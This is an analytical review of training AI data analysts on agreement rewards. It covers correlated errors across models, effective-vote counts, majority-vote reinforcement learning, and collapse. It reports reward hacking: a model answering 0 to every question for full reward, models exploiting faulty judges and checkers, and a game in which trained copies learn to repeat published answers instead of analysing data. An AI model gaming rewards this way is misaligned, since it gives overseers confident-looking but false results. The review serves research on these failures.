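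Identical requests could produce different results even at a temperature of zero. The estimated slopes varied in size and sign but formed clusters, which suggests that the models analyzed the data in a few distinct ways. Most of the variation seems to have come from how the models prepared the data, such as which of a person's records they counted as the first appointment. In most runs the models found no significant relationship, as a human analyst had, but a few runs could have led a reader to conclude that there was one.

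The advice to use two providers is sensible, since the models performed differently. But Cui and Alexander did not test whether models from different providers make less correlated errors. They also found that the models' reappointment rates were nearly always lower than the human analyst's where the two differed. If the human figures are right, models from three companies tended to err in the same direction.

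Changing models may not add much variety. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, asked 12 models from four companies to propose hypotheses that would extend published papers. Based on similarity in meaning, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas in materials science and 2.6 in biology. Ten from ten different models amounted to only 3.6 and 3.1. These are suggestions for research, so they can be similar without being wrong.

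*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. It used two public collections of answers, one covering 71 models and the other 349. In the smaller collection, the two models chose the same wrong answer in 60% of these cases, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the larger one, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

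Random choice underestimates how often analysts would agree on a wrong answer without common training, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Part of this agreement may therefore come from the questions themselves. The source makes little difference when analysts are rewarded for agreement, since a tempting mistake misleads the panel either way.

Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same company shared more wrong answers, but only by about 2 to 7 percentage points after accounting for other characteristics. Using models from different companies would therefore remove only a small part of the overlap. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Kim and colleagues report that *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found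 that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Shared mistakes also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, the accuracy of weaker models was overstated because the mistakes they shared with that model were marked correct. Rewarding analysts for agreeing with a panel's majority label could reward shared mistakes in the same way.

### How strongly the errors are correlated

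The effective-votes formula needs the correlation between errors, which the rate of matching wrong answers doesn't provide. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) measured this correlation for DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model, which Kota calls GPT-5 Nano in the text and GPT-4o in the tables. Kota gave the models identical search results and asked them to settle 1,189 questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events and somebody must later establish what happened.

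The correlations between pairs of models' errors were 0.53, 0.58 and 0.69. At the average correlation of 0.60, three models count as about 1.4 independent votes. The best single model was right on 82.4% of the questions and the majority on 82.9%, and all three models were wrong on about 114 questions. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right on about 91% of the questions, and all three models would have been wrong on only about seven.

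The shared search results caused some of these errors. For example, all the models concluded that the actor Glen Powell had not hosted *Saturday Night Live*, because none of the ten articles they received mentioned that he had. AI analysts that share a dataset are in a similar position, and replacing one of the models would not supply information missing from the data.

Agreement was still informative. Unanimous answers were right 88% of the time and two-to-one answers 58%. This difference was much larger than in the invented example with trap questions. When the models' average confidence was also high, unanimous answers were right 98% of the time. A designer could reasonably use disagreement among different models to decide which questions to send to a person.

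Error correlations were even higher in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average error correlation of 0.77. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because when something unlikely happens, even well-informed forecasters are wrong in the same direction. That applies to people as well, but the human range comes from earlier research, which may have used easier or harder questions.

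| Measurement | Task | Average error correlation between models | Most effective votes from any number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Judging the relation between two sentences | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Making rough numerical estimates | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Kota | Settling prediction markets | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Forecasting | 0.77 | 1.3 |

The last column is 1/ρ, which assumes that additional models would have the same average correlation. The tasks and definitions of error differ, so the table cannot be used to rank the models or show a trend over time. *Hidden Clones* (2026) gives a somewhat higher count of 2.5 to 3.6 effective voters for 17 models that answer questions about images. In that study, models from the same family tended to make similar errors, whereas Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear effect of family.

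Some published counts of effective votes measure agreement rather than shared errors. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models labelling software packages were worth about 1.6 independent ones, based on how often the models gave the same label, right or wrong. This method would count five models that labelled every package correctly as a single vote.

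Running each model several times won't necessarily reveal the errors that different models share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models were all wrong on 6 of 46 difficult science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both got a question wrong, each model's answers tended to be highly consistent from run to run. The sample is very small, and the paper treats the result as exploratory.

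Most of these models are no longer the best available, but the 2026 frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested also shared many of their errors. None of these studies measured how often AI analysts' errors coincide across complete data analyses. Researchers could measure this using simulated datasets with known effects, like the ones Gunsilius and colleagues used to study p-hacking.

### What a mixed panel gains

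Fortuna and Bertalanič provide the best numbers for comparing a mixed panel with a single-model one, because they measured error correlations within and between models on the same problems. The correlation was 0.906 for two answers from the same model and 0.591 for answers from two different models.

Consider a panel of 30 analysts, half running on one model and half on another. It contains 435 pairs of analysts, of which 210 share a model and 225 do not. Then

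average correlation = (210 × 0.906 + 225 × 0.591) / 435 ≈ 0.743

effective votes = 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.743) ≈ 1.33

| Panel of 30 analysts | Effective votes |
|---|---|
| 30 copies of one model | 1.10 |
| 15 copies of each of 2 models | 1.33 |
| 10 copies of each of 3 models | 1.43 |
| 6 copies of each of 5 models | 1.52 |
| 30 different models | 1.65 |

Adding a second model gives about two fifths of the gain from using 30 different models. Running the same models again adds almost nothing. Five models run once each are worth 1.49 independent votes, and 25 more runs of them raise this to only 1.52. With these correlations, a designer should spend money on a few different models before repeated runs, although repeated runs still show how much one model's analyses vary.

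The calculation assumes that the models are equally accurate, which real models rarely are. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested the benefit by combining five models of similar accuracy. The mixed team's error was 6.6% lower than the average error of teams that each used copies of a single model. But the mixed team was not reliably better than the team that used copies of the best model.

They also tried 4,928 mixtures of two to five models, and none did significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. Among the five-model mixtures, the team's error depended almost entirely on its members' average accuracy, and hardly at all on how correlated their errors were. Adding a weak model for variety could therefore easily increase the team's error. Choosing only strong models has a drawback too, because Kim and colleagues found that accurate models share more of their mistakes.

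A designer without known answers to test against may not be able to tell which model is most accurate. A mixed panel is then still useful as protection against choosing a weak model, since nearly all the mixtures did better than the average of their members' single-model teams.

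## What does an agreement reward do to the agent trained on it?

No published system trains AI analysts on their agreement, so the best evidence comes from test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025. In TTRL, a language model answers questions, mostly in mathematics, and trains on the majority vote among its own answers instead of an answer key. The method is called "test-time" because the model can train on the same questions it will later be tested on. The set-up resembles a trained panel of copies of one model.

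### From votes to updates

Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, set out the procedure. For each question, one round of training works like this:

1. The model makes N separate attempts, with some randomness, so the answers can differ.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each attempt and ignores the reasoning.
3. The most common answer becomes the majority label.
4. Each attempt that matches the label earns a reward of 1, and every other attempt earns 0.
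5. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that rewarded attempts become more likely and the others less likely.

The next votes then come from the adjusted model. Yang and colleagues used 12 attempts per question for their language models. Most experiments of this kind calculate the adjustment with an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each attempt's reward with those of the other attempts at the same question:

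advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes an attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. With ten attempts, the advantages are as follows.

| Attempts that match the label | Advantage of a matching attempt | Advantage of any other attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | +1.53 | −0.65 |
| 6 of 10 | +0.82 | −1.22 |
| 9 of 10 | +0.33 | −3.00 |
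| 10 of 10 | 0 | none |

Each attempt that matches a weak majority gets a strong push, even though weak majorities are the least reliable. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Hi-TTRL* when they trained a small mathematics model. The strongest pushes came when fewer than a quarter of the attempts agreed, which was also when they most often went to wrong answers. When nine of ten attempts agree, the remaining one gets a very large penalty, whether or not it is right.

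The same arithmetic connects TTRL to the agreement rewards for verdicts. Suppose six of ten analysts say "supported" and four say "not supported". Leave-one-out agreement gives each analyst in the majority 0.56 and each in the minority 0.33, while a majority label gives them 1 and 0. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, both rewards give the majority an advantage of +0.82 and the minority −1.22. With two possible verdicts, the choice between these formulas makes no difference to training. However, errors in verdicts may not behave like errors in mathematics.

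### The leading answer grows

Yang and colleagues analyse a question with one right answer and one wrong answer. Let p be the probability that a single attempt is right, and suppose the model makes three attempts. A unanimous group changes nothing, because every advantage is zero. A two-to-one vote for the right answer has probability 3p²(1 − p) and raises p. A two-to-one vote for the wrong answer has probability 3p(1 − p)² and lowers p. On average,

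change in p = c × p²(1 − p)² × (2p − 1)

where c is a positive number that depends on the learning rate. The squares appear because the same adjustment moves a probability less when it is already close to 0 or 1. The last factor sets the direction. If p is above one half, it rises towards 1, and if it is below one half, it falls towards 0. Yang and colleagues prove that the same holds for any larger odd number of attempts.

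In the earlier trap-question example, each analyst was right 90% of the time on ordinary questions and 10% of the time on trap questions. If training on one question did not affect the others, rewarding agreement would raise accuracy to 100% on ordinary questions and lower it to zero on trap questions. A designer would see overall accuracy rise from 74% to 80% and the analysts agree on every question.

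Near a tie, luck can decide which answer training reinforces. If p is 0.55, the majority of nine attempts is wrong 38% of the time. One wrong vote shifts the model only slightly, but that shift makes the next vote more likely to be wrong too.

In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) worked out the odds of each outcome. They call a question locked in once the probability of one answer reaches 95%. In one simulation, the model makes eight attempts per round at a question with ten options, two of them close leaders. The runner-up wins 30% of the time. In 90% of the runs, the lead changes for the last time long before a typical run locks in.

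They then trained three real models on multiple-choice questions. In the question sets they kept training for 300 steps, 1,792 questions locked in, and the winning answer stayed ahead on all of them. Before training, they had predicted the winners from each model's starting probabilities and from how strongly adjusting one answer would move the others. These predictions beat a statistical model fitted to the outcomes afterwards.

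All answers depend on the same weights, so training that makes an unpopular answer less likely can also make one of the leading answers less likely. An answer that starts slightly ahead may therefore lose systematically, even without an unlucky vote.

Verdicts are more like multiple-choice answers than open mathematical ones, so lock-in would probably affect AI analysts too, although this is an inference. Gao and Xiao's Sonnet agents split evenly between a measure that showed trading volume rising and one that showed it falling. If a designer trained those agents by rewarding them for agreeing with each other, they could settle on either verdict, and a second training run might settle on the other.

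### Large gains in mathematics

Majority-vote training has often worked very well. In *CoRE*, Mehrish and Vascon (2026) tested it on 42 combinations of model and benchmark, and accuracy rose by 20.4 percentage points on average. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 47.9% to 85.0%. The table gives average accuracy in two other sets of experiments.

| Model | Experiment | Before training | After majority-vote training |
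|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Xu and colleagues, five mathematics benchmarks | 20.3% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Xu and colleagues, five mathematics benchmarks | 19.0% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Xu and colleagues, five mathematics benchmarks | 16.9% | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yang and colleagues, seven benchmarks | 50.4% | 54.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Yang and colleagues, seven benchmarks | 44.7% | 46.1% |

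Yang and colleagues trained on mathematics problems but also tested on code and science, which probably explains part of the difference. With correct answers as labels, the same two models reached 57.9% and 47.1%, so for Llama, training on the majority vote produced more than half of the gain from training on correct answers.

Some of these gains may be weak evidence that the votes were good. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes an experiment that gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about why, but one explanation is that the model had already seen many of the test problems. Random rewards did little for models from other families or made them worse.

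Rewarding models for matching the majority vote has also lowered some models' scores. In Mehrish and Vascon's experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 23.5% to 21.2% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. One of the models that Yang and colleagues trained on questions with images fell from 51.9% to 48.0%.

### Full reward for answering zero

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest failure. Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions with majority-vote rewards, improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846 it was giving the final answer 0 to every question, and because all its attempts agreed, it earned the full reward of 1. In one example, the model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then answered 0.

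For an AI analyst, the equivalent would be to conclude "not supported" whatever the data showed. If all the analysts did this, each would get full leave-one-out agreement without doing the analysis properly. Rewarding null results as much as positive ones makes this shortcut available. The written analyses could still look competent, as the sucrose calculation did.

Gupta and Joshi report several similar failures from other studies. In one, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the training reward rose. In another, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. A study that trained models on large collections of questions found that every reward based only on a model's own outputs eventually led to collapse, and even the most stable settings collapsed within roughly 1,000 steps. In several experiments, a small amount of outside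 verification removed much of the problem.

At first, average accuracy can stay flat or rise even as a model stops being able to solve some problems. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which three models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while their average accuracy on a single attempt stayed flat or rose. The two-answer dynamics can produce this pattern. Suppose a model solves one problem 60% of the time and another 30% of the time. If training moves these figures to 100% and zero, average accuracy rises from 45% to 50%, but the model can no longer solve the second problem.

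Rahman and colleagues found that majority votes helped only models with extra training in mathematics. Llama-3.2-3B gained little until it had trained on written-out reasoning, and it gained most when it had also trained beforehand on 52 billion tokens (pieces of words) of mathematical text. Models whose reasoning did not support their own answers tended to learn the training answers without improving elsewhere. This suggests that majority-vote training mainly strengthens skills a model already has. We don't know whether today's agents are good enough at data analysis to benefit, and the answer may vary with the kind of dataset.

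### Why verdicts are riskier than mathematical answers

Majority-vote training works in mathematics even though the majority label is often wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, only 37% of the majority labels were correct at the start of training in Zuo and colleagues' work, but 92% of the rewards were.

A reward is correct if it is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. Suppose ten attempts at a mathematics problem contain three identical wrong answers, two right answers and five other wrong answers, all different. The majority label is the repeated wrong answer, so those three attempts wrongly receive 1 and the two right ones wrongly receive 0. The other five correctly receive 0, so half of the rewards are correct.

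Now suppose six of ten AI analysts wrongly conclude "supported" and four rightly conclude "not supported". The six earn 1 and the four earn 0, so all ten rewards are wrong. In general, when the majority label is wrong,

share of correct rewards = 1 − share with the majority answer − share with the right answer

With two verdicts, the last two shares always add up to 1, so none of the rewards can be correct.

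| Ten attempts, wrong majority | Wrongly earn 1 | Wrongly earn 0 | Correctly earn 0 | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: 3 identical wrong answers, 2 right, 5 scattered | 3 | 2 | 5 | 50% |
| Mathematics: 2 identical wrong answers, 1 right, 7 scattered | 2 | 1 | 7 | 70% |
| Verdicts: 6 wrong, 4 right | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0% |

On a hard mathematics problem, a model's answers may be so scattered that even the most common one is rare. Most wrong answers then don't match it, so they correctly earn no reward. Mehrish and Vascon warn that this protection disappears when many attempts make the same systematic mistake.

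Rahman and colleagues tested the effect of such mistakes by replacing some correct training labels with each model's most common wrong answer. On mathematics and science, Qwen models kept most of their gains with up to 70% of the labels wrong, but Llama models deteriorated at 50%. Gupta and Joshi cite another experiment with labels of this kind, in which average accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. So even wrong labels that match a model's own mistakes do not always do severe damage in mathematics.

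A designer could try to recover the protection by rewarding agreement on estimates instead of verdicts. Ten faulty analyses might give ten different estimates, so few of them would earn much reward. This is an inference from the mathematics results. It would fail if the faulty analyses shared a method, because their estimates could then be nearly identical, as they were among Gao and Xiao's agents that measured trading volume in the same units.

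### When errors cancel across questions

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) make the best case for majority-vote training in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. They argue that looking at one question at a time is misleading, because a training step combines the adjustments from a whole batch of questions and applies the total to the same weights. In their measurements, a question's own adjustment accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, and the rest came from the other questions in the batch. A single wrong label can therefore do little harm, but wrong labels matter if they all push the model in the same direction.

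Wilson and colleagues tested this on five models. For each model, they calculated two updates from the same answers, one with majority labels and one with correct labels. They compared the directions of the updates by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. After they corrected for the random choice of questions, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error for every model. The errors in the majority labels were about as unrelated to one another as random rewards would be, so they largely cancelled out.

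Wilson and colleagues also deliberately corrupted correct rewards in two ways. They flipped some at random, and they flipped a similar number by a rule that favoured short responses, penalising the longest correct ones and rewarding the shortest wrong ones. The table gives the cosine with the correct update for one model. (Estimates slightly above 1 are sampling error.)

| Share of rewards flipped | Flipped at random | Flipped by the length rule |
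|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random mistakes weakened the update but did not change its direction. With the length rule, 20% of mistakes were enough to ruin the update, and 30% turned it slightly away from the correct direction.

This explains a result that the two-answer dynamics cannot. Before training, one model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 difficult test problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would have changed. What the model learned from questions with good labels had corrected its answers to some questions where its own vote would have given it a wrong label.

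The evidence has limits, most of which Wilson and colleagues point out. Their training runs used only one model and were too short to contradict the collapses that other researchers saw after hundreds of steps. Correct labels also gave a better final result, raising the accuracy of the model's majority answer on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for majority labels. Small errors accumulated over successive steps slightly faster than chance would predict. Wilson and colleagues expect majority votes to fail where many questions share the same misconception, or where a model trains repeatedly on the same questions.

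Both conditions seem likely in data analysis. An analyst that habitually ignores survey weights might find a false association in one survey and miss a real one in another, so its wrong verdicts would look scattered. But training changes how the analyst works, and the reward would reinforce the habit whenever other analysts with the same habit confirmed its verdict. The errors would then add up across datasets, as they did under the length rule. AI analysts do have common habits, such as GPT-5.2's reliance on trend lines in the finance experiment. Such a habit may be sound, and nobody has measured whether the resulting training updates share a direction, so the comparison with the length rule is only an inference.

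A designer could check this before training by using simulated datasets with known effects. She could calculate the update from the panel's verdicts and the update from the correct verdicts, then compare their directions, as Wilson and colleagues did. A cosine close to 1 between the two would be a good reason to try an agreement reward, at least for a short run on similar data.

### Taking the label from another model

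In TTRL, each model supplies its own label. Yang and colleagues' method, Co-RL, trains two models at once and rewards each for matching the other's majority answer. The models share no weights, so neither directly reinforces its own mistakes.

Let p and q be the two models' probabilities of answering a two-choice question correctly. If each model trained on its own votes, both would end up right only if p and q were both above one half. Yang and colleagues show that if the models instead train on each other's labels, and are assumed to learn at the same rate, both end up right when p + q is greater than 1 and both end up wrong when it is less than 1.

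| Starting probabilities of the right answer | Each model trains on its own votes | The models exchange labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 | One right, one wrong | Both right |
| 0.6 and 0.3 | One right, one wrong | Both wrong |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | Both wrong | Both wrong |

Exchanging labels helps when one model is confidently right and the other is only moderately wrong. Yang and colleagues give an example in which each model is strong on the half of the questions where the other is weak, and both go from 55% to 100% accuracy. But a confidently wrong model can lower the accuracy of one that was slightly more likely to be right than wrong. And if both models have learned the same mistake, exchanging labels doesn't correct it.

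The strongest version of Co-RL paired models from different families and gave one of them reworded questions. It averaged 49.8% accuracy across four language models, compared with 47.9% for ordinary majority-vote training. Ordinary majority-vote training later collapsed in some runs, and by the end the Co-RL models were about 22 points more accurate on MATH-500.

Co-RL worked better when the two models agreed less. At the end of training, the majority answers of two models from the same family matched on 79.8% of questions, compared with 68.4% for models from different families and 60.4% when one model also saw reworded questions. Average accuracy rose from each version to the next, so ranking the three from most to least agreement would have ordered them from least to most accurate.

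The effect of exchanging labels is less clear when the models interpret a question differently. In Gao and Xiao's study, 80% of Opus agents and 3% of Codex agents measured trading volume in dollars. Suppose the two models' starting probabilities of saying that volume rose were therefore 0.80 and 0.03. These add up to 0.83, which is less than 1, so if Yang and colleagues' result applied, both models would learn to say that volume fell. They would settle on Codex's usual answer because Codex initially gave it with probability 0.97, while Opus gave its own usual answer with probability 0.80, even though neither answer was wrong.

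### Training against a frozen panel

The models in a frozen panel do not change, so training cannot make them converge on an answer. But the agent that proposes claims to the panel can still learn which false claims the panel tends to confirm.

Suppose 95% of a proposer's first claims are ordinary. Half of them are true, and the panel confirms exactly those. The other 5% are false claims that rest on a confounder the panel overlooks, such as time outdoors in the vitamin D example, and the panel confirms 90% of them. Confounded claims therefore receive 1.8 times as much reward on average as ordinary ones. If each round of training multiplies the odds that the proposer makes a confounded claim by 1.8, the results are as follows.

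| Rounds of training | Proposals that are confounded | Proposals the panel confirms | Confirmed claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 52% | 91% |
| 5 | 50% | 70% | 36% |
| 10 | 95% | 88% | 3% |

The panel is as good at judging claims after ten rounds as it was before the first. A designer who tested it on the proposer's early claims would have found it reliable, because 91% of the claims it confirmed were true. Its confirmations became less reliable because the proposer changed the mix of claims, and the rising confirmation rate would have looked like progress. Real training would not follow this simple rule exactly, but it would push the proposer in the same direction.

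Language models have exploited frozen judges in this way. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained against an AI judge that wrongly rewarded phrases that introduce an argument. Eventually, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, researchers planted a fault in an answer checker so that it accepted any response containing the word "python", and the model's true accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a similar fault worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. A proposer would therefore be most likely to exploit mistakes that the panel makes consistently, and copies of one model may make very consistent mistakes.

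A judge that is updated during training is not necessarily safer than a frozen one. In one study, a model learned to exploit a frozen measure of its own confidence after about 100 steps, while a measure updated along with the model held up for 150 steps. In longer runs elsewhere, updated judges collapsed too. Freezing can also make labels less useful. Wilson and colleagues found that majority labels from a frozen copy of the starting model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced much less of the improvement that correct labels would have given.

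Adding analysts to the panel helps only partly, because averaging reduces their individual errors but not the error they share. Afrin and Shihab split judges' errors into these two parts. Suppose each claim's score is the sum of its real merit, an error that all the analysts share, and the average of their individual errors. Suppose also that, across the claims a proposer might make, the variance is 1 for merit, 0.5 for the shared error, and 1 for each analyst's individual error. The shared error's variance is also the covariance between any two analysts' errors, so it stays at 0.5 however many analysts are added.

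When a proposer selects claims with high scores, some of the surplus above the average score comes from merit and some from error. If the parts vary independently and follow normal distributions, then

expected share of the surplus from one part = covariance of that part with the score / variance of the score

| Analysts on the panel | Surplus from merit | Surplus from shared error | Surplus from individual errors |
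|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 10 | 63% | 31% | 6% |
| 100 | 66% | 33% | 1% |

The larger panel is better because more of the surplus reflects merit. But almost all of the remaining error is shared, so the analysts will agree closely about the claims they overrate. These figures are optimistic for two reasons. They are based on a proposer that draws claims at random and keeps the best, whereas a trained proposer would learn to make the kinds of claims that have large shared errors. They also depend on claims differing widely in merit. If the proposer had already used up the well-supported claims and the variance of merit were only 0.1, 82% of the surplus would come from shared error, even with a hundred analysts.

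A designer could repair the panel whenever she found a weakness. Gupta and Joshi report an attempt at this with an AI judge that approved certain meaningless strings. Researchers trained the judge to reject the strings they had found, and the average number of wrongly approved responses in a training run fell from 655 to 42. But when they searched again, they found new strings that the repaired judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time. False claims about data would probably be harder to find, because a person can recognise a meaningless string at a glance.

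## Could the agents settle on a fashionable result?

Analysts who are rewarded for agreeing can base their agreement on something other than the data. If the published literature already answers a question, every analyst can repeat that answer without communicating with the others. A small game shows when this would increase their reward.

### Two analysts and a published answer

Two AI analysts test a long list of hypotheses, half of them true. Each reaches the right verdict 70% of the time when it works from the data. The literature has a verdict on every hypothesis and is right 60% of the time. All errors are independent. Each analyst earns 1 when the two analysts' verdicts match and 0 otherwise.

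If both analysts follow the data, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If one of them repeats the literature instead, the probability is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. If both repeat the literature, they always agree.

| An analyst's expected reward | Other analyst follows the data | Other analyst repeats the literature |
|---|---|---|
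| Follows the data | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Repeats the literature | 0.54 | 1.00 |

Each analyst does best by doing what the other does. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither analyst gains by changing course alone. But repeating the literature raises the reward from 0.58 to 1.00 and lowers accuracy from 70% to 60%.

The honest outcome is also fragile. Suppose the other analyst repeats the literature on a share q of the questions. Following the data then earns 0.58 − 0.04q, and repeating the literature earns 0.54 + 0.46q, so repeating the literature earns more once q exceeds 0.08. In a panel of ten with leave-one-out agreement, this happens if just one of the other nine analysts always repeats the literature. If the reward depends on matching the majority of the other nine, it happens if two of them do.

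Following the data is stable here only because the analysts are more accurate than the literature. On harder questions, where the data lead each analyst to the right verdict only 55% of the time, copying the published answer earns slightly more than following the data, even when the other analyst follows the data (0.510 against 0.505). Copying would be sensible on those questions because the literature is right more often than the analysts. But the designer would get back the published answer instead of new analyses, and it would look like independent confirmation.

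### Why training can find the better-paid outcome

Two human teams would need some reason to expect each other to copy. Copies of one model don't, because they share weights. A training update that makes one copy more likely to repeat the literature does the same to all the others. If every copy repeats it on a share q of questions, then

agreement = 0.58 − 0.08q + 0.5q²

| Share of questions on which each copy repeats the literature | Agreement | Accuracy |
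|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.0% | 70.0% |
| 8% | 57.7% | 69.2% |
| 25% | 59.1% | 67.5% |
| 50% | 66.5% | 65.0% |
| 100% | 100% | 60.0% |

Agreement is lowest at a copying rate of 8%. A model that starts below that rate learns to copy less, while one that starts above it learns to copy more, and as it does, agreement rises and accuracy falls. This is a form of lock-in, but the models settle on an answer they knew before they saw the data. They don't need to exchange messages or plan to collude.

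Whether copying is rewarded from the outset would probably vary between questions. It is on the hardest ones, and the habit could then spread to others, since Wilson and colleagues found that most of the change in a model's answer to a question came from training on other questions. If a frozen panel already favours published answers, the agent that proposes claims can learn to propose what everyone believes.

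*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a model of learning agents in which truthful reporting was much more stable when the scoring rule rewarded it most. In this game, copying earns the highest reward if agents are rewarded simply for agreeing.

### How isolated analysts could know the popular answer

The most direct way for agents to settle on a fashionable result is to recall it from training. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* ranks its three tasks by how likely the findings were to be in the models' training data. The red-card study ranks highest, and in pilot runs some analysts reported its published result instead of analysing the data. An auditor that reads an analyst's code can catch this, but it would have more trouble with an analyst that runs a real analysis and lets the remembered answer guide each analytic choice, because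 each choice could be defensible.

Recall did not produce a consensus in that experiment, though. The analysts still disagreed about red cards, and the four models' rates of support were closest together on television news, the task they were least likely to have seen. GPT-5.2 did not reproduce the human teams' answers about the futures market either. Models that may know a published result don't automatically repeat it, at least when they aren't rewarded for agreeing.

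Textbook methods can also lead agents to a fashionable result, even when they don't know the result beforehand. When every run fits a trend line, as GPT-5.2's runs and the Claude agents did in the finance experiments, any answer that depends on trend lines becomes the common one. Bisht and colleagues argue that a field's consensus acts as a model's prior, its belief before it sees any evidence. Journals favour positive results and ideas that fit the prevailing theory, so the published work a model learns from is skewed towards both. Later training favours answers that human raters find familiar, which Bisht and colleagues say reduces the variety of a model's output.

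Their experiment is consistent with this, since hypotheses from different companies' models were nearly as alike as those from a single model. But the experiment doesn't show that familiar literature caused the similarity, and a popular hypothesis isn't necessarily false.

The effect could grow over time. If a panel confirms a fashionable claim and somebody publishes the confirmation, later models will train on it and be more likely to recall the claim. Bisht and colleagues cite experiments in which successive generations of models trained on AI-written text produced less and less varied output.

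A third route is the wording of the question. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, describing a hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a modest effect compared with asking analysts to look for support. A modest effect may be enough in a trained panel, because every analyst reads the same question and gets the same hint. If the hint were right as often as the literature is in the game, training would strengthen the habit of following it once analysts did so on a little over 8% of questions.

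### Do agents follow data that contradict them?

An experimenter could test this directly by altering a famous dataset so that it no longer supports the original finding. For example, they could change the red-card data so that skin tone made no difference, then count how many agents still reported a bias. No published experiment appears to have done this with agents that carry out full analyses, so nobody knows how often their conclusions would match the altered data.

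The nearest evidence comes from two studies that Bisht and colleagues cite. Ríos-García and colleagues (2026) examined more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised a belief in response to contrary evidence in only 26% of cases. The underlying model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, while the software built around the model accounted for 1.5%, so adding a critic or a checklist might not help much. Ding and Li (2025) found that language models in simulated research could extend known results but consistently missed anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis.

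These results are discouraging, but whether agents ignore evidence is a slightly different question from whether they settle on a fashionable result. An agent that ignores evidence may be sticking to its own first guess, and a group of such agents would agree only if they started with the same guess.

### The speed of light in 1941

Physicists have also converged on wrong values. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, compared historical values of physical constants with later, better ones and found that physicists had often claimed too much precision. For example, a 1941 review by the physicist Raymond Birge put the speed of light at 299,776 km/s, with a stated uncertainty of 4 km/s. The modern value is 299,792.458 km/s, so the review was wrong by about four times its stated uncertainty. Several measurements from the preceding years had agreed closely,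 and all had been too low.

One explanation is selective checking. A physicist whose result differs from the accepted value looks for mistakes and usually finds some, while one whose result matches has less reason to look. Published values therefore drift towards the accepted one, even when each correction is legitimate. An AI analyst that debugs its code only when the answer is unexpected would bias its results in the same way.

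But the precedent doesn't prove that physicists were following fashion. Several of the low measurements used the same kind of electrical shutter to chop up a beam of light, so they may have shared an instrumental fault. The physicists also differed from isolated analysts in that they could read each other's results and weren't paid in proportion to how closely they agreed. New instruments corrected the error around 1950, but a panel that reanalyses one fixed dataset has no equivalent source of correction.

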